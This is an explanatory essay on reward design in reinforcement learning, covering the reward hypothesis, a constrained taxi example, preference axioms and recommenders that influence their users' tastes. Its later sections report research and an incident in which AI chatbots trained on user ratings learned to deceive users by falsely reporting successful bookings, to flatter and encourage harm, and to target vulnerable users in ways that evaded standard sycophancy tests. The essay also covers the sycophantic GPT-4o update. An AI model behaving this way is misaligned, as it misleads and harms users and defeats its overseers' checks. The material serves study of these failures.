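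Systems that generate and test reward code automate trial and error, so their results depend on how they score the trained cars. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), which generates reward code for ordinary driving, scores each reward by the success rate of the cars trained on it. A car that crashes halfway and one that never leaves its parking space both count as failures, so this measure ranks them equally.

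## A taxi with a safety limit, and goals that one reward cannot express

Most faults in the driving rewards can be fixed, for example with a larger penalty for crashing or a new term for the passengers' comfort. But a designer may also have a goal that no reward can express. In 2004 Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed that no such goal exists. According to his reward hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. Abel and colleagues criticize this and other assumptions in "Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning".

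*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) identifies the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. Some ordinary goals, such as a taxi company's limit on risk, do not meet them.

### Two claims about reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) points out that a single reward number can weigh several objectives against each other, trade present gains against future ones and reflect a preference for or against risk. The reward can also come from a person who watches the agent and gives a thumbs-up, which covers goals that the person recognizes only on sight.

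If the goal is to follow one particular policy, a suitable reward always exists. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) construct one by giving the agent a reward of 1 whenever it takes the action that the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it takes another. A designer must already have the policy to write down this reward.

Sutton also co-wrote "Reward is enough", but its main hypothesis is that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as "subserving the maximisation of reward". A squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger has to recognize nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects might learn about tides, invent tools or set up a company to collect pebbles. AlphaZero received a reward only at the end of each game, yet it learned openings and tactics that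 Go researchers had studied as separate problems. Silver and colleagues offer their hypothesis as a conjecture and don't guarantee how quickly such an agent would learn.

Either claim could be false while the other is true. A goal without a suitable reward would refute the reward hypothesis, but intelligence might still arise from the many goals that do have one.

### A limit on average risk

On each trip, a taxi can drive fast or slowly. Driving fast earns 10 at a risk of 0.2, and driving slowly earns 6 at no risk. The company wants to maximize expected earnings while keeping the expected risk per trip to at most 0.1.

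A taxi that drives fast with probability $p$ earns $6 + 4p$ on average at a risk of $0.2p$. The safety limit caps $p$ at 0.5. The best policy is therefore to toss a fair coin before each trip and drive fast on heads, which earns 8 on average.

Suppose the company tries to express this goal as a single reward, earnings minus $w$ times risk. Driving fast is then worth $10 - 0.2w$ and driving slowly is worth 6.

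| Weight on risk | Fast | Slow | Fair coin | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 10 | 8 | 6 | 7 | fast |
| *w* = 20 | 6 | 6 | 6 | all tie |
| *w* = 30 | 4 | 6 | 5 | slow |

Below 20 the taxi always drives fast, and above 20 it always drives slowly. At exactly 20 every mixture of the two is equally good, so the taxi has no reason to prefer the coin to driving fast on every trip, even though driving fast on every trip breaks the limit. Any other reward for the two actions has the same problem, because the expected reward of a mixture is an average of its parts and cannot exceed the better part.

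The weight of 20 is still informative, because it is the rate at which the taxi's earnings would rise if the limit were raised. Raising the limit by 0.01 would let the taxi drive fast on 5% more of its trips and earn 0.2 more, which is 20 times the increase. The company could also keep raising the weight when the average risk is above the limit and lowering it when the risk is below. The taxi would then switch between fast and slow driving and could come close to the right mixture over time. But its reward would keep changing, and Sutton's hypothesis is about a fixed reward.

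The taxi's problem is a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximizes one expected sum of rewards while keeping others within limits. Bowling and colleagues report that Csaba Szepesvári showed in 2020 that combining the rewards into one does not in general solve such problems. The theorem that every finite MDP has a deterministic optimal policy doesn't apply to constrained MDPs, since the best policy here has to randomize.

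### Different actions in two states

A machine alternates between a left and a right state, whatever the agent does. In each state the agent chooses action 1 or action 2, and its task is to choose different actions in the two states. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses this task to show the limits of a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step.

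Write $V_{12}$ for the value of taking action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right. A suitable reward would have to make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones, so in particular

$$V_{12} > V_{11} \quad\text{and}\quad V_{21} > V_{22}.$$

Adding the inequalities gives $V_{12} + V_{21} > V_{11} + V_{22}$. But if the machine starts on the left, the value of a policy that takes action $a$ on the left and $b$ on the right is

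$$V_{ab} = \frac{r(\text{left},a) + \gamma\, r(\text{right},b)}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Both sides of the sum therefore contain the same four rewards with the same weights, so they must be equal. This contradiction rules out every Markov reward. Abel and colleagues add that changing the discount factor or the transition model doesn't help.

In a blog post with the same title, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give the more natural example of a robot that should go all the way around a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, which cannot be determined from its position.

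Such tasks are common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 sets at a time, for small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

The paper also describes an efficient test for whether suitable rewards exist. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards, each weighted by how often the policy collects it, so the requirement that one policy is better than another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method, either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. The test only needs to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single action.

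Abel and colleagues tried the method on a grid with a goal and a fire, where the robot sometimes slips sideways. They counted only two very cautious policies as acceptable, and the method found a reward that made exactly these two optimal. A Q-learner with this reward quickly learned one of them. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behavior.

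A reward found in this way may not work in another environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so the designer has to know where the agent will operate.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the 2021 theorem too strongly, as the claim that every finite environment has a task that no Markov reward can express. The original claim is only that some environments have such tasks. An environment with a single state has none, because a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the others always works.

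### A penalty for variance

An agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 next. To favor a high total with little uncertainty, it maximizes the mean of the total minus $\lambda$ times the total's variance.

If it always chooses 1, the total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of the first number, the total is always 1. The scores are

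$$1.5 - 0.25\lambda \quad\text{and}\quad 1,$$

so choosing the opposite is better when $\lambda$ exceeds 2. The agent can do this only if it remembers the first number. At $\lambda = 4$, an agent without memory can score at most 0.5, by always choosing 1.

Bowling and colleagues use this example to show that a Markov reward cannot always express an attitude to risk. If the state leaves out the first number, an ordinary reward always has an optimal policy that ignores that number, but in this example every optimal policy depends on it.

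### Four axioms for comparing gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified the conditions under which an agent's preferences amount to maximizing the expected value of a number. Bowling and colleagues apply this theory to agents that act over time by taking the outcomes to be histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. A gamble assigns a probability to each history. $A \succsim B$ means that gamble $A$ is at least as good as gamble $B$, and $A \sim B$ means that they are equally good. The mixture $pA + (1-p)C$ yields $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise.

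| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two gambles, $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$, or both. |
| Transitivity | If $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$. |
| Independence | $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$, for every $C$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. |
| Continuity | If $A \succsim B \succsim C$, there is some $p$ for which $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$. |

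Independence is the least obvious. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana. A coin toss will decide whether they get chocolate or a piece of fruit, and they have to choose the fruit before the toss. Their choice matters only if they get fruit, and in that case they would rather have the apple. So they should choose the apple, however the coin is weighted.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem says that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility $u$ whose expected value ranks all gambles correctly. One such utility assigns 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any other outcome is the probability $p$ at which it is as good as a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. Continuity guarantees that such a $p$ exists, as it did for the indifference points for self-driving cars.

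The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, since adding a constant to every utility or multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. Abel and Ho therefore compare reward to the syntax of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different reward functions can mean the same thing if they express the same preferences.

The four axioms already guarantee a reward of some kind. Let the reward for a step $t$ after a history $h$ be the increase in utility that the step brings:

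$$r(t;h) = u(h\cdot t) - u(h),$$

where $h\cdot t$ is the history $h$ followed by $t$. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole run, apart from a constant. But calculating each one may require a record of everything that has happened so far, which a real agent may not be able to keep.

### The fifth axiom and the Markov reward theorem

Bowling and colleagues add an axiom that makes this record unnecessary. Write $t\cdot A$ for the gamble $A$ with the step $t$ placed in front of every history. The axiom, called temporal $\gamma$-indifference, requires for each step a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$,

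$$q\,(t\cdot A) + (1-q)\,B \;\sim\; q\,(t\cdot B) + (1-q)\,A, \quad\text{where } q = \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}.$$

The utility difference between $t\cdot A$ and $t\cdot B$ is $\gamma(t)$ times the utility difference between $A$ and $B$. Suppose that $\gamma(t) = 1$ and that a fair coin will give a taxi driver either a good week or a bad week. Before the toss, the driver must choose which of the two weeks would start with an added hour in traffic. The axiom implies that the driver should not care which one.

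The theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a utility $u$, a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ with

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where the expected value of $u$ ranks the gambles. The reward and the discount depend only on the step itself.

The main part of the proof is short. Give the empty history a utility of 0, and let $r(t)$ be the utility of the step $t$ alone. Now put a history $h$ in place of $A$ and the empty history in place of $B$. Taking the expected utility of both sides gives

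$$\frac{u(t\cdot h) + \gamma(t)\cdot 0}{1+\gamma(t)} = \frac{r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)}{1+\gamma(t)},$$

and multiplying by $1+\gamma(t)$ gives the theorem's equation. Applying the equation to one step after another turns the utility of a run into

$$r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3) + \cdots$$

If every step has the same discount, this is the return that the battery robot maximized.

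The theorem applies to rankings of gambles over histories, but a designer wants to compare policies that may run forever. Bowling and colleagues assume that one policy is at least as good as another if its histories are at least as good at every length beyond some point. Policies that produce the same histories are therefore equally good.

### Which condition each goal breaks

| Goal | What it breaks | Can more memory repair it? |
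|---|---|---|
| Highest earnings within a limit on expected risk | independence and continuity | no |
| Different actions in the two states | temporal γ-indifference | yes |
| High mean and low variance | temporal γ-indifference, and also independence | only for the best policy |
| A certain action in a state the agent never reaches | the assumption that only histories matter | no |

The taxi company prefers slow driving to fast driving, because fast driving breaks the limit. If each is mixed equally with slow driving, fast driving becomes the fair coin, which earns 8 within the limit, while slow driving still earns 6. The company's preference reverses, which violates independence.

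The coin ranks first, slow driving second and fast driving third, so continuity requires some mixture of the coin and fast driving to be exactly as good as slow driving. But adding even a little fast driving to the coin pushes the risk above 0.1, which makes the mixture worse than slow driving. With none added, the coin is better than slow driving, so no probability makes them equal and continuity fails.

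In the two-state machine, action 2 on the right is better than action 1 if the agent took action 1 on the left, but worse if the agent took action 2 on the left. The fifth axiom rules out this reversal, because under it an earlier step can shrink or remove the difference between two continuations but never reverse it.

Bowling and colleagues attribute the variance example to the fifth axiom, but the scoring rule also violates independence. A guaranteed total of 2 scores higher than a guaranteed total of 1. Mixing each equally with another total of 1, which the agent gets when the first number is 0, changes the scores to $1.5 - 0.25\lambda$ and 1, so the order reverses when $\lambda$ exceeds 2.

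The last row of the table comes from another example by Abel and colleagues, in which the agent never leaves the left state. The only acceptable policy takes action 2 on the left and action 1 on the right. No reward can make it better than the policy that takes action 2 in both states, because the two behave identically. A designer who cares about the right state presumably thinks the agent might end up there. The transition model should then include some probability of reaching that state, which would allow a reward to distinguish the two policies.

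### Adding memory to the state

A simple way to repair the two-state task is to add the agent's previous action to the state and give a reward of 1 whenever the new action differs from it. This reward is Markov with respect to the larger state, and the agent maximizes it by alternating. Bowling and colleagues cite later work from 2022 in which Abel and others construct such states more generally.

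In the variance example, the state can include the first number, and the agent can get a reward of 1 for choosing the opposite number. This makes the right policy optimal, but it doesn't reproduce the scores of all the other policies. No reward can do that, even with unlimited memory, because variance, unlike expected reward, is not an average over outcomes.

Memory can also hold a running total. Abel and Ho describe 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues in which the agent tracks such a "stock" and can therefore pursue goals like keeping its return within a certain range. In the example above, an agent whose goal is a total of exactly 1 could receive a reward at the end if it has that total. Unlike the variance penalty, this goal satisfies independence, because it scores each run separately.

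No amount of memory lets a reward express the taxi's original goal, because even a reward based on the whole history is averaged over histories. A reward can express a similar goal, in which the company forbids two fast trips in a row. The state then includes the speed of the last trip, and a large penalty enforces the rule. The best policy alternates between fast and slow, earning 8 per trip at an average risk of 0.1. This reward would penalize the coin, which sometimes comes up fast twice in a row, although the coin was acceptable under the original limit.

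Memory also increases the number of states, so the engineers of ACAS X left a ten-second timer out of their table. Abel and colleagues warn that rewards based on the entire history may be impractical to learn from for the same reason.

### Is an average limit a reasonable goal?

Defenders of a single reward can reply that the taxi company is being inconsistent. Suppose the taxi's only road is closed half the time, and the taxi stays in the garage when it is closed, with no earnings and no risk. Early in the morning, the company doesn't know whether the road is open. A plan to drive fast if it is open has an expected risk of 0.1, which is within the safety limit, and it is the best plan available. An hour later the road turns out to be open. Driving fast now has a risk of 0.2, which is over the limit, so the company has to abandon its plan even though nothing unexpected has happened.

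Constrained MDPs violate what Bowling and colleagues call sequential consistency, the principle that what is best after a given history should not depend on histories that might have happened but didn't. The principle follows from independence, but they consider it much harder to reject than independence itself.

The variance agent has the same difficulty. At the outset, it plans to choose 0 if the first number is 1. Once it has received the 1, the uncertainty is gone, and choosing another 1 would only raise its score. The plan is also strange because it never yields more than always choosing 1 and yields less half the time.

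The reply is weaker if the limit applies to a fleet. With a hundred taxis on different roads, the closed roads are no longer mere possibilities, since the taxis that stay in their garages lower the total risk. A city that limits its yearly accidents has good reason to care about this total. The decision problem then has to describe the whole fleet, because one taxi's history does not show how much risk the others have taken.

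### The case for several rewards

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply to "Reward is enough". They argue that an agent should receive a vector of rewards, with a separate number for each objective, such as safety, punctuality and energy use. They also think an AI that maximizes a single number is more likely to behave unsafely or unethically.

One of their objections is that a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose the taxi can also drive at a moderate speed, which earns 7.5 at a risk of 0.1. A company that limits the risk of each individual trip to 0.1 would choose this speed. But if the reward is earnings minus $w$ times risk, no weight makes moderate driving the best choice, because it beats slow driving only if $w$ is below 15 and fast driving only if $w$ is above 25.

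A single reward can avoid this problem, because the penalty doesn't have to be proportional to the risk. The company could subtract 100 for each unit of risk above 0.1. Fast driving would then be worth 0, moderate driving 7.5 and slow driving 6. If the limit applies to the total risk over many trips, the state has to include the total so far.

Another objection concerns lexicographic preferences, which rank options by one objective and use the next only to break ties. If safety always comes first, the taxi drives slowly however much it could earn by driving fast. In this example, any weight on risk above 20 makes the taxi drive slowly. But if driving fast earned 4 more at a risk of only 0.0001, the weight would have to exceed 40,000, and no finite weight works for every possible road. Such preferences violate continuity, because no gain in earnings can make up for any increase in risk.

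Theorists can drop continuity and still have a usable theory. Bowling and colleagues report that Melvin Hausner did so in 1953, extending the utility theorem to several dimensions. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for lexicographic MDPs. A defender of continuity can answer that hardly anyone wants strict priority. A taxi that put safety strictly first would never make a trip, because every trip has some risk.

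Vamplew and colleagues also argue that several rewards help an agent adapt. If a taxi has learned the earnings and the risk of each policy separately, it can switch policies immediately when the company raises the weight on risk from 10 to 30. A taxi that has received only the combined number must learn again. However, Silver and colleagues allow an agent to learn from signals besides its reward, so the taxi could observe its earnings and risk separately and still maximize one number.

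Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that no single signal could combine pain and hunger. They note that evolution may select for reproduction alone, but an animal has many drives of its own, and these work on different time scales. An animal must respond to pain immediately but can go hungry for hours or days. The theorem doesn't support their conclusion, because the reward for eating can depend on how hungry and how injured the animal is, as long as the state includes both. The theorem requires only that the animal's choices satisfy the axioms.

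People's choices are often inconsistent, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is different from the behavior of someone pursuing it, so a person with a consistent goal may still choose badly.

Both sides claim to have the more general theory. Silver and colleagues treat problems with several objectives as special cases of maximizing reward, while Vamplew and colleagues note that a single reward is a vector with one entry. But an agent with a vector of rewards still needs a rule for combining the entries before it can choose what to do. If that rule satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, following it is equivalent to maximizing the expected value of a single utility function.

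Vectors of rewards are therefore more expressive than a single reward only when they break an axiom. According to Bowling and colleagues, Shuwa Miura proved in 2022 that vectors of Markov rewards can express strictly more tasks in MDPs than single Markov rewards. The consequences depend on which axiom they break. Violating the fifth may only mean that the state needs more memory, whereas violating independence can lead to the taxi company's change of plan.

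Having several rewards also complicates games. If every player has finitely many options and one reward to maximize, there is always an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change policy. Vamplew and colleagues report that an equilibrium is no longer guaranteed when each player has several rewards.

### Preferences with gaps

Completeness requires an opinion about every pair of gambles. Someone can be indifferent between an apple and a banana without violating the axiom, but they violate it if they have no view on how to compare justice with mercy. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on such cases, and note that in 1962 Robert Aumann developed a utility theory that does not require completeness.

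A small improvement to one of two options can show whether a person is indifferent between them or cannot compare them. Someone who finds two jobs equally good should prefer one once its salary rises by \$100, but someone who cannot compare the jobs may still have no preference.

The taxi company's ranking of policies might also have a gap. Suppose its managers agree that the weight on risk should be between 10 and 30 but cannot agree on a number. They might then rank one policy above another only if it is better at every weight in that range. Fast driving is worth 8 at a weight of 10 and 4 at a weight of 30, while slow driving is worth 6 at every weight, so the managers would leave the two unranked.

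A defender of a single reward can point out that the taxi has to drive at some speed anyway. A weight of 15 is consistent with every comparison the managers agree on and settles the rest. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh make a similar point about tasks that specify only some comparisons. A designer can usually fill in the missing comparisons in more than one way, and if one of the resulting completions satisfies the axioms, a reward can express it.

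This is enough to choose a speed, but nobody can tell from the reward alone which comparisons came from the managers and which the designer added. At a weight of 15, fast driving is worth 7 and slow driving 6, although the company never judged fast driving to be better. If the designer had chosen 25, slow driving would have ranked higher.

### Why discount, and by how much?

The theorem also gives a reason for discounting besides keeping the return finite. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive a similar formula from memorylessness, an axiom that is easier to judge. Under this axiom, what has already happened should not change the ranking of possible futures. Together with the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, memorylessness implies that each step has a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows.

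These axioms do not fix the multiplier's value. It can be 1, and under memorylessness it can be larger than 1, so that a step makes the future matter more. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to get a plain sum of rewards, where every multiplier is 1.

The discount factor can also differ from step to step. Bowling and colleagues credit Silviu Pitis with arguing in 2019 that a fixed factor cannot express every rational preference. Suppose each taxi trip is one step and the company discounts by 0.99 for every ten minutes. The factor is then 0.99 for a ten-minute trip and $0.99^6$, or about 0.94, for an hour-long one. A fixed factor would discount both trips equally.

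This corrects the usual formula but doesn't refute the reward hypothesis, because the agent still maximizes a sum of single rewards. Murphy interprets a fixed discount as a chance that the run stops, as do Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, and the same interpretation works for varying discounts. If no discount exceeds 1, the designer can replace the discounts with an extra probability $1 - \gamma(t)$ of ending the run at each step, although the model then includes endings that never happen in reality.

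Discount factors that vary by step do not justify every kind of impatience. Bowling and colleagues describe a person who prefers \$110 in 101 days to \$100 in 100 days, but who takes the \$100 when the hundredth day arrives. A fixed daily factor gives the same choice in advance and on the day. With a factor of 0.95, waiting is better, since the \$110 is worth \$104.50 on the hundredth day, while with a factor of 0.9 it is worth \$99 and taking the \$100 is better. Letting the factor vary by step doesn't produce the reversal either, because the factor for the hundredth day is the same whether the person considers it in advance or on the day. The reversal requires a factor that depends on how far away the day is.

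Without discounting, some policies cannot be compared. Suppose one taxi earns 2 on every odd day, while another earns 1 on the first day and 2 on every even day. Their totals are 2 and 1 after one day, 2 and 3 after two, and 4 and 3 after three, and the lead continues to change every day. Bowling and colleagues compare policies by which one stays ahead in the long run, so under their rule neither policy is at least as good as the other. With any fixed discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the first taxi's return is higher by $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$.

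*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) relaxes the formula further. It still requires people to agree with their future selves once the next state is known, but it lets their attitude to risk and the way they weigh the present against the future depend on everything that has happened so far. The paper gives axioms under which such preferences can still be calculated one step at a time, then looks for a smaller state that can replace the full history.

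## Recommenders and chatbots rewarded by the people they influence

In all the problems so far, the designer fixed the reward before the agent acted. A recommender system, which chooses what a person sees next in a video app or a social network, usually gets its reward from that person's reactions. What it shows can change the person's taste, and therefore the reactions it is rewarded for later.

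### Ten days with a recommender

Suppose a recommender serves one user for ten days and can offer either familiar or provocative items. The user initially gives familiar items a reward of 0.6 a day. Provocative items get only 0.2 a day for the first three days, but the user acquires a taste for them and gives them 0.9 a day from the fourth day on. A user with the new taste would give familiar items only 0.3 a day.

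| Taste used to rate all ten days | Familiar items | Provocative items |
|---|---|---|
| The user's taste on each day | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| The original taste | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| The new taste | 3.0 | 9.0 |

The first row gives the return as usually defined, so the optimal policy is to serve provocative items. By the user's original taste, those ten days are worth 2 instead of 6. Even though the recommender's model is accurate and it measures every reaction correctly, the best policy depends on which version of the user's taste the designer uses to value the items.

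Which policy has the higher return also depends on the length of the run. Showing familiar items earns more in runs shorter than seven days, and showing provocative items earns more in longer ones. At seven days, both policies have earned 4.2.

### Dynamic-reward MDPs

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe such situations as dynamic-reward MDPs, or DR-MDPs. A DR-MDP adds the person's "cognitive state" $\theta$ to an ordinary MDP. This covers everything that affects the person's evaluations, including tastes, beliefs and moods. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the transition model

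$$P(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$$

gives the probability that an action changes the situation, the person or both. The return over $H$ steps becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

which has no definite value until somebody says which $\theta$ should rate each step.

If one policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have, the choice of $\theta$ makes no difference. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. The ten-day example is ambiguous because the person's original taste favors familiar items and the new taste favors provocative ones.

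Adding information to the state solved some of the problems in the previous section, but adding the user's taste doesn't determine how to score a run. The result is an ordinary MDP, and a designer who makes each day's reward the user's rating on that day has chosen the first row of the table. Carroll and colleagues point out that the designer still has to choose how to score a run even if the state includes the full history.

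### Eight candidate standards

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to make that choice. For the third column below, suppose that without the recommender the user would see familiar items and keep the original taste.

| Standard | What rates each step | Best in the ten-day example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the taste at that step | provocative | rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
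| Final reward | the taste at the end | provocative | ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | the taste at the start | familiar | can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | the taste the person would have had without the system | familiar | can still lead to harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time | the taste at that step, if the system leaves its development unchanged | familiar | rules out helpful influence |
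| Myopic reward | the taste at that step, ignoring all later steps | familiar | misses delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | one taste that the designer considers correct | depends on the taste | somebody has to decide which taste is correct |
| ParetoUD | every taste the person could have | familiar | often permits only inaction |

Real-time reward and final reward both fail in an example about a man named Bob. Bob gives a reward of 10 for each step in which the system leaves him alone and −100 for each step in which it shows him conspiracy theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 for more of them and −100 for being left alone. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 in real-time reward, while leaving him alone earns 30. Under final reward, showing him conspiracy theories is optimal even over a single step, because the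 converted Bob also rates the step that converted him.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for problems in which the person can change once and never change back. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, maximizing real-time reward over a long enough run always leads to the change. In the ten-day example, the averages are 0.9 after the change and 0.6 without it.

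Relying on Bob's initial taste protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by that standard keeps him one, and would convert him back if he happened to change his mind. Asking him about his taste again from time to time may not help, since he will want more conspiracy theories if he has come to believe in them.

Maximizing reward by a person's initial taste can also lead an assistant to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that maximizes his initial reward pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though the reward is −10 per step by his later taste. The natural-shifts standard has the same result, because without the assistant he would have kept his ambition. Carroll and colleagues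 consider this a failure but acknowledge that such judgments are open to dispute. Someone who values achievement above happiness might favor the man's initial ambition.

No single horizon prevents both clickbait and harmful changes in users' tastes. A short horizon prevents the change of taste in the ten-day example, but it encourages clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

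Their own proposal, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), considers only policies that every version of the person rates at least as highly as having no system. Among these, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. For Bob, the only such policy is to leave him alone.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight standards either cause undesirable influence in some case or are too cautious to be useful. They use deliberately simple examples and do not rule out a better standard. But they assume that the designer already knows every reward function and how the person changes, so better measurement alone would not solve the problem.

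### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Social networks usually reward their recommenders for engagement, a proxy based on behavior such as clicks, replies and viewing time. In April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would reply or stay on a tweet for at least two minutes.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared this ranking with what 806 users in the United States said they wanted. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected for each user. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet.

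The table shows the effect of Twitter's ranking compared with the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much each outcome varies in the chronological timeline.

| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents | −0.17 |
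| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had found that users spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. The ranking therefore raised the proxy, but it selected political tweets that users wanted less than those in the chronological feed.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's tweets by the user's own answers. This reduced anger and partisanship, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility toward that side stayed about the same. A variant that broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets sharply reduced hostility without increasing like-minded content.

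The audit measured reactions to individual tweets at a single point in time, so it doesn't show that Twitter changed anyone's taste. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months and found no significant effect of the ranking on hostility between political camps. Those experiments could not capture a slower effect, in which people learn to write the kind of posts the ranking favors.

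### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

Chatbot developers can also use ratings from users as a reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already received safety training.

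Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot encouraged drug use or violence when a user wanted encouragement, and it agreed with extreme political views. When a booking failed, it falsely reported success. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the bad consequences. This last setting, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic, is the closest to the ten-day example, because the advice changed what users did and therefore how they rated the rest of the conversation.

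In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users gave high ratings for harmful answers. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and behaved well with nearly everyone else. This policy is optimal if, for example, most users rate honest answers 0.8 and flattering ones 0.4, while the vulnerable 2% rate them 0.2 and 0.9.

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.788 |
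| Flattering with everyone | 0.410 |
| Flattering only with the vulnerable 2% | 0.802 |

The third policy gains an average of only 0.014 over honesty, so a company monitoring the average would hardly notice the difference. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, did not detect the targeted behavior either.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the chatbot's test scores but had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped reporting false successes and began talking users out of booking instead.

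All these results come from simulations. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter if even a small share of real users rate answers in this way. Their main experiments used conversations of only one or two turns because training over longer ones was unstable. They therefore did not test a gradual change in taste.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A related problem affected real users when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

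OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an A/B test before the release, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive reactions. It changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

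The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it partly relied on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. It said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

The episode is weaker evidence about causes than a controlled experiment would be, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment, and its account does not cover how much the ratings contributed or whether the update changed anyone's views.

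### Evidence from 2026

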